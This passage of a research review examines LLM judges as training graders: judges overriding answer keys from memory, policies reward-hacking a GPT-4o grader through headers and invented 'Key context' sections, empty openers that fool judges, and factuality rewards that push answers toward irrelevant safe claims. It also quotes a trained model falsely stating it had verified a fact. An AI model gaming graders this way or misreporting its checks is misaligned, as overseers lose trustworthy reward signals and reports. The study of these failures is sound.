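This test is harder to interpret than it first appears, because the original key contradicts the judge's memory on these questions. If any such conflict reduced accuracy, accuracy should have been lower with the original key, but it was about the same with both keys. A likely reason is that judges held weak beliefs about questions they had got wrong. If so, a conflict does harm mainly when the judge's belief is strong.

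Two other results fit that interpretation. Swapping in a famous person, such as Elizabeth II, caused larger drops than swapping in an obscure one. Drops were also larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly, which a model is less likely to have learned firmly.

The researchers also read 50 cases in which GPT-4o had graded correctly under a random swap but graded incorrectly when told to reason first. In all 50, GPT-4o used outside knowledge to dispute the key in its written reasoning. In the Mowgli case, it wrote that the reference was incorrect and that the answer should be Shere Khan, then marked an answer wrong even though it matched the key. Because the researchers chose cases where reasoning had made the verdict worse, the sample shows how the failure happens but not how common it is.

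Part of the effect may come from how absurd some of the swapped answers were. A judge told that Mowgli's enemy is Bing Russell has good reason to suspect that the dataset is corrupted, and random swaps did far more damage than plausible ones. On SciQ, GPT-4o lost 48.7 percentage points under random swaps and 22.0 under plausible ones. The 22.0-point loss is probably the better guide to real training data, where a wrong or surprising answer key usually still names the right kind of thing.

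### What better prompts did

The standard prompt in these tests was a grading template that OpenAI published with its SimpleQA benchmark. It tells the judge to grade against a "gold target" but has no instruction for cases where the target conflicts with the judge's own memory, so GPT-4o arguably broke no rule by relying on its memory.

Lee and colleagues tested that possibility with a prompt that told GPT-4o to use only the gold target and ignore outside knowledge. They also tried worked examples of swapped keys, step-by-step reasoning, and a majority vote over several rounds of reasoning. These are the percentage points of accuracy that GPT-4o lost on SciQ when the key was swapped:

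| Prompt | Random swap | Plausible swap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| "Use only the gold target" | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Worked examples | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 66.2 | 17.8 |
| Reasoning with a majority vote | 65.4 | 11.8 |

None of the prompts removed the problem. The explicit instruction helped somewhat but left a loss of 34 points, so an ambiguous prompt can't be the main explanation. Worked examples did not help on SciQ. Asking for reasoning increased the loss under random swaps but reduced it under plausible ones, to about two points on two of the other datasets.

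### Is it a fundamental limit?

Lee and colleagues conclude that they have found a "fundamental limitation" of using language models as judges. Their best argument is that larger models did no better. For example, Qwen-2.5-32B lost more accuracy than Qwen-2.5-7B, perhaps because a larger model has memorized more facts that can conflict with the answer key.

Their own results for GPT-5 are hard to reconcile with this. Its largest loss across four datasets and both kinds of swap was 2.8 points. The limit isn't fundamental to language models if one of the 13 judges nearly avoids it, though it may be common among models of a certain generation or type.

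The ordinary Qwen-3-30B lost 49.3 points on SciQ under random swaps, while the thinking version, which is the same size, lost 13.8. Telling GPT-4o to reason made it do worse under the same swaps, so the thinking version's advantage probably comes from how developers train reasoning models and not from writing out the steps. But only three of the judges are reasoning models, and the smallest, Qwen-3-4B with thinking, still lost 40 points. The two versions of Qwen-3-30B may also differ in other parts of their training.

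The prompt experiments are also inconclusive, because they used only GPT-4o, one of the judges most affected. Newer models may well follow answer keys even more closely than GPT-5. Claude Opus 5.5 followed them almost perfectly in the solar cell study, although few of those keys could have contradicted anything it remembered.

This failure seems avoidable with a strong enough judge, but it remains a practical risk because small judges and judges that skip the reasoning are attractive for being cheaper to run. In Han and colleagues' test, Qwen3-14B rejected 17% of correct answers and accepted 10% of wrong ones even when given the answer key.

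### New and disputed facts

Developers may want to teach a policy about events that happened after the judge was trained. Suppose the question is who the British monarch is, the answer in the key is Charles III, and the judge was trained before September 2022. If the judge relies on its memory instead of the key, it will reward the policy for answering Elizabeth II.

Lee and colleagues trained no policy, but their figures give some idea of how often this might happen. Under plausible swaps on SciQ, all 13 judges passed the answer that matched the key more often than the original answer. The reward would therefore still favor the matching answer on average, but by a smaller margin. Qwen-2.5-72B passed the matching answer 97% of the time and the original 59% of the time, while GPT-5 passed them 100% and 4% of the time. Facts that change often seem to be the safest, since judges defer to the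 key on those. The risk is greatest when a fact changes after being stable for decades, or when the key corrects something that most of the judge's training text gets wrong.

A judge that always follows the key will misgrade answers when the key is wrong. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the older benchmark and found that 15 were incorrect or reached the right result by invalid reasoning. They also gave judges deliberately false keys. On the questions GPT-4o could answer, agreement with human experts fell to 0.21, compared with 0.46 for judges with no key. Sometimes a judge graded an answer correctly despite the false key. Krumdick and colleagues count this as a correct grade, but Lee and colleagues, whose swapped keys were also all false, count it as a failure.

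Whether a judge should defer to the answer key depends on which is more reliable on the given question. A judge should follow keys that experts have checked, but if a language model wrote the keys and nobody checked them, a judge that never objects will pass every mistake on to the policy.

Keys also go out of date or leave out acceptable answers. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, took answers from a public dataset that had labeled them by comparing them with a key. They estimate that about 30% of the answers labeled incorrect were factually correct. Judges that saw only the key repeated many of these mistakes. Answers that matched the key were rarely wrong, so the paper's grader accepts any match and checks retrieved evidence only when the answer differs. It took away about half as much credit from correct answers as the key-only judges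 did, but it gave wrong answers an average score of 0.07 out of 1, compared with 0.03 from the strictest key-only judge.

A disputed question may have no single correct answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) concludes that a reference answer helps a judge if it is the only acceptable answer and does harm if it is one of many. There is strong evidence for the benefit. In one test, a reference answer raised a judge's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on right and wrong answers, from 0.645 to 0.919. The harm is less well supported. A judge checking summaries flagged more of the correct sentences as errors when it had a reference, but the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods.

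## A grader won over by layout instead of correct answers

A judge with the answer key can still accept answers that don't match it, and training can make those answers more common. In *When the Judge Gets Played*, Su (2026) describes encountering this problem by accident.

Su wanted a mix of rewards that would teach a policy to decline unanswerable questions without getting worse at math or ordinary factual questions. Su trained each of four models with GRPO on four mixes, for 16 runs. One mix was all math and another was all HotpotQA, a public set of factual questions. The other two combined both with a smaller share of questions meant to teach abstention.

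For HotpotQA, GPT-4o compared each answer with the answer key, and the policy earned a reward of 1 if GPT-4o graded the answer "correct" and 0 otherwise. The grading prompt was OpenAI's SimpleQA template, which Lee and colleagues also used when they swapped answer keys. GPT-4o then graded the policies on 150 questions from SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of OpenAI's benchmark that was not used in training.

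Fifteen of the sixteen runs looked normal. In the other, which trained Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA alone, the SimpleQA score stayed near 5% for about 400 steps and then climbed to about 95% within a few hundred more. The HotpotQA score rose from about 30% to about 95% over the same period.

A model with 4 billion parameters could hardly have reached that SimpleQA score by answering correctly. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 commercial models without search. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 55.3% right, and GPT-4o got 34.4%. Real gains from training are also much smaller. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method, designed partly to improve factual answers, that raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 18.9% to 28.3% on the original SimpleQA.

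### Looking for the right answer in the text

Su searched each response for the reference answer or its significant words. These are the results on a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training:

| Policy | Contained the reference answer | GPT-4o marked correct | Share of "correct" responses without the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 8.0% | 5.3% | 12% |
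| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA only | 6.7% | 31.3% | 85% |
| Qwen3-4B, one of the mixes | 10.0% | 4.7% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA only | 4.0% | 4.0% | 33% |

In the suspect run, GPT-4o passed 47 of the 150 responses, 40 of which lacked the reference answer. (Su's summary describes the 6.7% as a share of the responses marked correct, but the table gives it as a share of all responses.) GPT-4o passed 29% of the responses that lacked the reference answer, compared with less than 1% before training. The same thing happened on HotpotQA, where it passed 50.7% of responses although only 16.0% contained the reference answer.

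Text matching misses correct answers that are worded differently, and it credits responses that mention the right name but give another as the answer. But for each of the other three policies in the table, only one or two of the passed responses lacked the reference answer, so such errors probably don't explain a count of 40.

The judge's score on SimpleQA reaches about 95% on the training curve but 31.3% on the fixed sample. Su calls the fixed sample the cleaner snapshot but doesn't explain the gap, which is much too large to come from the choice of questions. The diagnosis is based on the fixed sample, so it is safer to say that the judge's score rose about sixfold with no gain in accuracy.

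Random variation in the grading doesn't explain the result either. Su had GPT-4o grade the same SimpleQA responses five more times, and it passed between 32% and 34% each time. Between 95% and 97% of the responses got the same grade in all five rounds. This consistency makes the fault harder to find. Haas and colleagues looked for weaknesses in the same grader by having it grade each response ten times with high randomness, then reading the responses whose grades varied most. That method finds responses that are graded inconsistently, but it would probably miss those that get the same wrong grade every time.

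### Testing the layout

On HotpotQA, 59% of the policy's responses had headers, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had a made-up "Key context" section, compared with at most 13%. Its responses were also much longer and used more bold text and bullet points.

To find out whether the style was responsible, Su had GPT-4o rewrite responses with headers and bullets while leaving the answers alone, and then had GPT-4o grade them again. Su repeated the test with GPT-5 doing the rewriting. The figures are the percentage marked correct:

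| Policy | Questions | Original | Rewritten by GPT-4o | Rewritten by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | SimpleQA | 5.3 | 17.3 | 20.0 |
| One of the mixes | SimpleQA | 4.7 | 16.7 | 22.0 |
| HotpotQA only | SimpleQA | 31.3 | 41.3 | 30.0 |
| Before training | HotpotQA | 24.0 | 31.3 | 36.0 |
| One of the mixes | HotpotQA | 24.0 | 36.7 | 39.3 |
| HotpotQA only | HotpotQA | 50.7 | 46.7 | 45.3 |

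GPT-4o's rewriting raised the other policies' scores by about 7 to 12 points, more than tripling their SimpleQA scores. Su concludes that GPT-4o is biased toward structured answers. The HotpotQA-only policy gained nothing in three of its four comparisons, which Su attributes to its style already suiting the judge about as well as any could. That explanation doesn't fit the fourth comparison, where rewriting raised the policy's SimpleQA score by 10 points.

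One weakness of the test is that GPT-4o and GPT-5 know far more of the answers than Qwen3-4B does, so either may have corrected some while rewriting, despite the instruction. GPT-5 knows more than GPT-4o, and its rewriting raised the other policies' scores more. Su doesn't report how many rewritten responses contained the reference answer, which would have shown whether the rewriting corrected answers. Using a short program to insert headers and bullets would be a cleaner test, since it can't correct anything.

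This objection doesn't affect the main finding, because the 40 wrong responses came directly from the policy. But it does leave open how much of the effect came from layout, since an invented "Key context" section adds content as well as formatting and may have influenced the judge by seeming to support the answer.

### How a style can double the score

A judge's pass rate depends on the share of answers that are correct (a), the share of correct answers it accepts (t), and the share of wrong answers it accepts (f, the false-acceptance rate).

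pass rate = a × t + (1 − a) × f

Suppose 30% of a policy's answers are correct, and the judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. The judge then accepts 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 35.5% of all answers. If the policy learns a style that gets 60% of its wrong answers accepted, that rises to 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 70.5%. The reward has nearly doubled, but accuracy is still 30%. Without that style, the policy would need about 71% accuracy to earn the same reward.

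The judge in this example would have done well in a test before training, when 91.5% of its verdicts were correct. Once the policy has found the style, the same judge is right only 56.5% of the time. OpenAI's check of the SimpleQA grader has the same limitation, because it used ordinary answers and no policy had yet trained against the grader. In that check, reported in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) read 300 graded answers and disagreed with the grader on two.

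Wrong answers are also the source of the extra reward, so a policy that is usually wrong has the most to gain. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) uses the same formula to show that the pass rate can exceed accuracy, a, by at most 1 − a. In the main experiment, a small Qwen3 model answered grade-school math problems without showing its reasoning, then judged its own answers without an answer key, and those verdicts served as the training reward. Its pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while its accuracy stayed at about 20%, which is close to the largest gap possible. When Zhou instead rewarded exact matches with the known answer, the gap hardly changed and accuracy rose by about 3 points. The wrong answers that fooled the judge got shorter, so layout wasn't what fooled it.

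### Why only one run?

Four of Su's 16 runs were all math. GPT-4o graded HotpotQA answers in the other 12, and only one of those 12 went wrong. Two experiments with deliberately faulty graders suggest why the same fault might matter in one run but not in another.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on sums, using a program that checked results correctly except that it also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and otherwise worked mostly as before. Its accuracy improved for a while and then stalled, because almost every answer now earned full reward. When the word was "python", the model began writing code and making up the code's output, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero.

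Further runs with three-word phrases showed that whether the policy learned to exploit a phrase depended on how often it already used the phrase and whether the phrase tended to appear in right or wrong answers. Rare phrases that appeared mostly in wrong answers usually disappeared before the policy could exploit them. The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of harm. In another test, the checker accepted near misses, and accepting them on only one side of the right answer did more harm than accepting them on both sides, even though the one-sided checker started with fewer errors.

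Chance also affects whether a model learns to exploit a grader's errors. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that also accepted one wrong answer to each. Before training, about 13% of the rewarded answers were wrong. After training, that share fell to 2.5% when each problem had a different accepted wrong answer, but averaged 16% when all the problems shared the same one, because what the model learned on one problem carried over to the rest. A layout that raises the grader's score on any question resembles the shared wrong answer. However, the ten runs behind the 16% average differed only in their random seed, yet ended anywhere from 2% to 56%. Su's sweep had only one run for each combination of model and mix, so a repeat of the same run might have looked normal.

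### Credit for empty answers

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) was prompted by a training run in which the policy learned to write almost nothing, whereas Su's learned to write more than the question required. Qwen2.5-72B graded a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers against a key, and during training the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of the trained policy's responses consisted entirely of the words "Thought Process:", and the judge marked about 90% of all the responses correct.

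Zhao and colleagues then gave a range of judges, all of which had the answer key, ten responses that contained no answer, on questions from five datasets. Four of the responses were a blank space or a punctuation mark. The other six were openers such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in four languages. The table shows how often each judge accepted these responses, on average and for the combination of response and dataset it accepted most often.

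| Judge | Average accepted | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 160,000 grading examples | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with 20,000 empty answers added | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Claude did worst when the answer submitted for a math problem was a blank space. The Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters accepted fewer empty answers than those with 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a large judge solves the problem itself and then compares the answer key with its own solution instead of with the response it is supposed to grade. That would be related to the tendency of judges to rely on memory over the key.

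Removing the question from the grading prompt, which left the model nothing to solve, cut Qwen2.5-72B's average on grade-school math from 87.6% to zero. This supports the explanation, but only partially at best, because the average on NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning and taking a majority vote of five had inconsistent effects. Together they cut Qwen2.5-72B's average on a set of mixed-subject questions from 51.4% to 5.3%, but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average on grade-school math from 12.8% to 87.6%.

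The last row of the table shows the fix Zhao and colleagues propose. They took 20,000 questions from an existing set of grading examples, had GPT-4o mini write a solution to each, and kept only the opening sentence, such as "To solve the problem, we need to find the mode, median, and average". They labeled all of these incorrect, added them to the 160,000 original examples, and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set. None of the ten test responses was among the additions, so the judge hadn't simply memorized which responses to reject.

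The added examples didn't make the judge too strict, either. Its agreement with human graders, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.90, compared with 0.80 for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B and 0.91 for the judge trained without those examples. Even without them, the trained judge accepted only 1.1% of the empty answers, so most of the improvement seems to have come from ordinary training in grading, though both trained judges also used a different prompt from the untrained one. The added examples mattered most in the worst case, where the acceptance rate fell from 11.5% to 2.9%.

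These tests used a fixed list of responses, but a policy trained against the new judge would keep producing new ones and be rewarded for any the judge wrongly accepted. Rejecting an empty opener is also easier than rejecting a page of well-organized text with the wrong name in it, and the repair included no examples of such pages.

### Su's five-line prompt

To stop the reward hacking, Su replaced the long SimpleQA template, which includes worked examples and rules about typos, hedging and rounding, with a five-line prompt. The new prompt asks whether the predicted answer is semantically equivalent to the gold answer and allows only "CORRECT" or "INCORRECT" as a reply. Su reports having since trained many more combinations of models, data and prompts without seeing reward hacking again.

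The new prompt may well be better, since it directs the judge to the one comparison that matters. But its clean record is weak evidence of that, because the old grader rarely failed either. If the old grader fails in one run out of 12, 20 more runs with it would all be clean about 18% of the time. That chance drops below 5% only at 35 runs, and Su doesn't say how many runs the clean record covers. The old grader's true failure rate could also be much lower than one in 12, in which case even 35 clean runs would be weak evidence.

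Besides rewording the prompt, Su removed the grader's "not attempted" option, lowered its sampling temperature (a setting for randomness) from 0.5 to 0, and cut its maximum reply from ten tokens to four. Any or none of these changes may have helped. Zhao and colleagues' standard prompt was similar to Su's new one. It had no worked examples and told the judge to compare only the final answer with the reference and reply with a single word, also at temperature 0. GPT-4o still accepted more than half of the empty answers in its worst case.

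Haas and colleagues instead lengthened the SimpleQA template when they revised it, from 963 words to 1,124. Among other changes, they told the grader to consider only the part of the response that directly answers the question, which might also have kept a "Key context" section from influencing the grade. Neither Su nor Haas and colleagues report how their revised grader handles the responses that fooled the old one.

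Hacking may also be harder to notice now. Su uses the new grader for both training and evaluation, so a style that fools it would raise both scores. The old grader had the same weakness, and Su caught the problem because a score of 95% was absurd. A rise from 5% to 12% would have looked like progress. Searching the responses for the reference answer would catch smaller cases and takes little effort.

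Testing the new prompt directly would take almost as little effort. Su could use it to grade the 40 wrong responses that the old grader passed and count how many are rejected. To find out whether the new prompt prevents hacking during training, Su would have to repeat the Qwen3-4B run several times with each prompt, changing nothing else.

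## Meta's experiment with rewarding true claims in long answers

Su's grader misapplied its criterion, but a criterion can also be missing. At Meta, Chen and colleagues trained the same model with several versions of a reward, some of which left out particular criteria, so their experiment is an unusually clean test of what a policy learns without these criteria.

### Reasoning models made more unsupported claims

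The project began as an attempt to fix reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Chen and colleagues compared two of them with similar models that answer directly, using six sets of questions that call for long factual answers. They used VeriScore to count supported and unsupported claims, and GPT-4o to compare each reasoning model's answers with its counterpart's. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins.

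| Model | Reasons first | Factual precision | Detail level | Win rate against counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 55.0% | 30.7 | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 44.7% | 27.0 | 55.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | No | 51.4% | 21.9 | |
| QwQ 32B | Yes | 38.3% | 27.3 | 68.0% |

GPT-4o preferred the reasoning models' answers even though a smaller share of their claims was supported. A high win rate therefore doesn't show that answers are accurate, so the experiment needed both measures.

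In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) found the same pattern for these two pairs on three other benchmarks. They also read 200 cases in which DeepSeek-V3 was right and DeepSeek-R1 was wrong, and traced most of the errors to a false step in the reasoning. Chen and colleagues suspect that the developers' reinforcement learning concentrated on math and code and neglected factual accuracy, but they didn't test this directly.

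Results for newer models are mixed. In *HalluWorld* (2026), extended thinking cut Claude Opus 4.6's errors about what a supplied text said from 3.7% to 1.7%, but raised its errors about cause and effect from 20.1% to 25.2%. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that reasoning models still hallucinate more than other models, but that a larger reasoning budget did not make the problem worse. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) reports that thinking helped Qwen3 models answer some trivia questions they would otherwise have missed, but also led them to get some wrong that they would have answered correctly without it.

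Thinking before answering can't be the whole problem, because Meta's training produced a reasoning model that was much more precise than the ordinary model it started from.

### A reward with three parts

That starting model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which answered from memory, without a search engine. Chen and colleagues had a larger model write 7,000 questions, such as "Why do some materials conduct electricity better than others?" They used 3,000 to teach the policy to reason about facts. The policy wrote ten answers to each question, imitating two worked examples, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the answer with the highest factual precision. They used the other 4,000 questions for reinforcement learning with the variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The policy wrote four answers to each of these.

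By running VeriScore's steps in parallel, the researchers cut the time to check an answer to under five seconds.

The reward for an answer was

R = F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × J

- F is the number of supported claims, which is also the answer's detail level.
- T is the total number of claims.
- J is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the base model's own answer, and 0 otherwise.
- λ and μ are weights that the researchers choose. Setting one to zero removes that criterion.

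The first term is factual precision, with 1 added to the denominator so that an answer with no claims doesn't cause a division by zero. The second term rewards detail, and its logarithm makes each additional claim worth less than the one before. The third term rewards relevance and general quality. Answers had to put the reasoning and the final answer in separate marked sections, and any answer that broke this format got −1 regardless of its content.

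The judge behind J was the original Llama model. It wrote its own answer to the question, then compared it with the trained model's answer and chose the better one. It was prompted not to verify any facts. Keeping fact-checking separate was sensible, since an 8-billion-parameter model checking facts from memory would probably have rewarded many false claims.

### Three answers to one question

In an early run, the researchers asked a model "Who is Leon Wildes?" It replied that Wildes was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. A relevant answer would have mentioned that Wildes is best known for defending John Lennon against deportation.

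VeriScore made no mistake here, since the facts about immigration law did have support. The fault was the omitted criterion, relevance.

The table shows how the reward treats three hypothetical answers to the same question. The short answer makes two safe claims. The detailed answer makes 40 claims about Wildes, 33 of them supported. The off-topic answer makes 60 claims, mostly about immigration law, and 54 are supported. Suppose that the judge prefers only the detailed answer to the base model's, and that the logarithm is natural.

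| Reward | Short | Detailed | Off-topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 0.667 | 0.805 | 0.885 |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 0.678 | 0.840 | 0.925 |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 0.667 | 0.905 | 0.885 |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 0.678 | 0.940 | 0.925 |
| All three, heavy detail (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 0.777 | 1.258 | 1.286 |

The off-topic answer scores highest whenever the reward leaves out relevance. With relevance included, the detailed answer scores highest unless detail is weighted so heavily that the 54 true claims count for more than the judge's preference. The relevance bonus is only 0.1, so an off-topic answer with a large enough lead in precision would still win. Whether the bonus is big enough depends on how accurate the policy can be while staying on topic.

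### What each criterion changed

Chen and colleagues trained the policy under the same five settings. The figures are averages over the six sets of questions, and the win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the policy's answers to the base model's.

| Reward | Factual precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, untrained | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
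| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, heavy detail (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone raised it by almost 25 points, but GPT-4o preferred the base model's answers more than half the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to claims that were true but had little to do with the question.

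Adding a small reward for detail improved both factual measures but lowered the win rate. The answers gained about 8.7 claims on average, and 8.3 of these (95%) had support. When the researchers looked at the answers, they found general statements that are easy to get right. A 95% success rate is expected for such statements but implausible for difficult facts about an obscure lawyer.

However, the detail term seems too small to explain eight more true claims per answer. For an answer with 30 supported claims out of 40, one more true claim raises the precision term by 0.0064 and the detail term by only 0.0003. Some of the difference may be chance variation between training runs, since Chen and colleagues report a single result for each setting.

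The evidence for the effect of relevance is stronger. Adding the relevance term raised the win rate by 10.9 points when the reward excluded detail and by 14.9 points when it gave detail a small weight. The incentive was substantial, because winning the comparison added as much reward as about ten points of precision. Precision fell by 1.6 points in the first case and 7.4 in the second, so there was some trade-off between the two qualities, as the economic theory of omitted tasks assumes.

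With the heavy weight on detail, the policy wrote 88% more supported claims than the base model, and the win rate fell back to 45.7%. Here the incentive was large enough to explain the result, since going from 30 supported claims to 60 added about 0.07 to the reward, two-thirds as much as the judge's preference did.

Chen and colleagues consider two of the settings reasonable in practice: precision with relevance, and all three with light detail. They chose the first for their main model. Its 54.4% is a real lead over the base model on these questions. The 51.8% may not be, because the sampling error in an average over nearly 1,800 test questions is a little over one point.

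### The same trade-off in another model

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a separate team, which used VeriScore as the reward for Qwen3-8B. The share of incorrect claims in the model's long answers fell from 61.9% to 40.6%, but its score on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model judges general helpfulness, fell from 54.7 to 42.2. The researchers found that the model had learned to write accurate but irrelevant information and trivially true, high-level statements. The smaller Qwen3-4B lost only 3.3 points on AlpacaEval.

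They also tested a reward for general quality alone, which Meta's experiment did not include. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 10, and training on these ratings raised the share of incorrect claims from 61.9% to 65.4% for the larger model and from 66.2% to 68.1% for the smaller one. This may be because the judge gave little weight to accuracy. In one example, correcting a factual error raised an answer's rating by only 0.1. The increases in incorrect claims were small, but rewarding overall quality clearly did not provide the missing incentive for accuracy.

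### Why the answers didn't get shorter

Chen and colleagues expected a reward for precision to produce shorter answers. This happened in the first stage of training, when fine-tuning on the most precise of ten answers cut the detail level from 23.5 to 17.5 supported claims per answer. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 29.0 in the main model, although the detail term added nothing to that model's reward.

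The precision term helps explain this. As Amatya and colleagues point out, F/(T + 1) favors the longer of two equally precise answers. A single true claim scores 0.5, ten true claims score 0.91, and fifty score 0.98. The 1 in the denominator was added to prevent division by zero, but it also removes the easiest way to game the reward, which is to answer with one safe sentence.

This advantage is tiny once an answer has 40 claims, so there must be more to it. Suppose the policy is considering one more claim, and p is the probability that the checker will find support for it. Adding the claim raises the expected precision term if

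p > F/(T + 1)

For an answer with 30 supported claims out of 40, the threshold is 0.73. The policy raises its expected reward by adding claims with a higher probability of being supported and deleting claims with a lower one. This matches the results for the precision-only reward, in which supported claims rose by 6.5 per answer and unsupported claims fell by 12. The same incentive also explains the drift off topic, because the safest claim to add is often a general one.

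The policy could improve this way without learning any new facts. Asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the base model listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine among its psychiatrists and gave a made-up number of emergency visits per year. The trained model left out both claims, kept the true statement that the emergency department is one of the city's busiest, and added the street address. In its reasoning, it wrote that the address should be correct "as I've verified it before". The model had no means of verifying anything, so a statement like this is poor evidence that it checked the claim.

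Rewarding precision can make answers less detailed. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the Chinese company Baidu rewarded a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for the average truthfulness of its claims, as estimated by a small model trained for the purpose. An average gives no credit for making more claims, and the reward also penalized very long answers. The trained model's recall, measured against a target of 32 supported claims, fell from 0.66 to 0.37 on one benchmark and rose slightly on another. Its win rates against the base model were 36.8% and 15.3% on the two benchmarks where Baidu measured them.

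Baidu's results also contradict the idea that rewarding detail makes answers less helpful. When its researchers rewarded a different starting model for FActScore precision, the win rate on LongFact, one of the benchmarks Meta used, was 29.6%. Adding the number of claims to the reward raised it to 70.3%. Baidu's results probably differ from Meta's because Baidu told its judge, GPT-4.1, to rank answers on factuality and comprehensiveness, so additional true claims counted in an answer's favor. Meta's test compared how well the answers followed instructions.

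### Was it the reward or the training method?

Chen and colleagues also tried Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which needs less compute. It trains on a fixed set of paired better and worse answers instead of scoring new answers as the policy changes. They picked the pair with the largest gap in factual precision from ten answers to each question. The two answers had to be within about 10% of each other in length, because the more accurate one tends to be shorter and DPO would otherwise teach the policy to write less.

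| Training | Factual precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO with precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

DPO matched GRPO on precision but had a much lower win rate. Chen and colleagues attribute GRPO's advantage to both their reward and the use of fresh answers during training. But the DPO pairs reflected only precision, while the GRPO reward also included relevance, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. The GRPO run that rewarded only precision is a closer match to DPO, and its win rate was 43.5%. Of the 16.6-point gap between DPO and the main GRPO model, about 5.7 points are therefore associated with the change of method and 10.9 with the relevance term.

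Meta could have settled the question by choosing the DPO pairs with the full reward. Baidu did something similar with its own reward, which combined the truthfulness estimate with a checklist of facts the model was known to be able to state. Choosing the DPO pairs with that reward instead of FActScore raised the win rate from 47.2% to 56.9% on LongFact and from 44.4% to 52.4% on another benchmark. This also suggests that much of DPO's poor performance at Meta came from the reward used to choose the pairs.

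### Automatic scores in training and testing

No person checked the claims or compared the answers in Meta's experiment. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and cite the cost of human checking. They also warn that training against VeriScore may have adapted the policy to VeriScore's quirks.

To reduce that risk, they used different models for training and testing. During training, Llama-3.3-70B extracted and checked the claims, while the tests used the two smaller models that VeriScore's developers had trained for those tasks. The base Llama model judged relevance during training, and GPT-4o judged the win rate in the tests. If the policy had only learned to exploit one model's quirks, its scores should have dropped when the models changed.

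This precaution doesn't guard against errors that the training and testing tools share. Both versions of VeriScore rely on Google results, so a claim that misleading search results appear to confirm could pass both. The relevance reward and the win rate are also similar, since both use a language model to judge whether an answer is better than the base model's. The rise in win rate shows that the policy learned to write answers that the new criterion rewarded and that GPT-4o also rated as better, but it doesn't show how many of the remaining claims a reader would find relevant.

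The main model's win rate varied across the test sets. It was 65.2% on LongFact and ranged from 47.1% to 59.8% on the other five, with an average of 52.3% across those five. The synthetic training questions were modeled on examples from LongFact, though not on the test questions themselves.

The researchers discarded one automatic measure, in which a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rated how much the policy's reasoning helped its answers, from 0 to 10. The model gave the vast majority a 9 and the rest an 8, and the researchers suspected that it might not be able to rate this reliably.

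The gains in precision are large and appeared on all six sets of questions, but they come from one laboratory's training runs on one small model. When Amatya and colleagues reran the method with about a tenth of the training steps, precision rose only slightly and the detail level fell.

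## Five factuality rewards rerun independently

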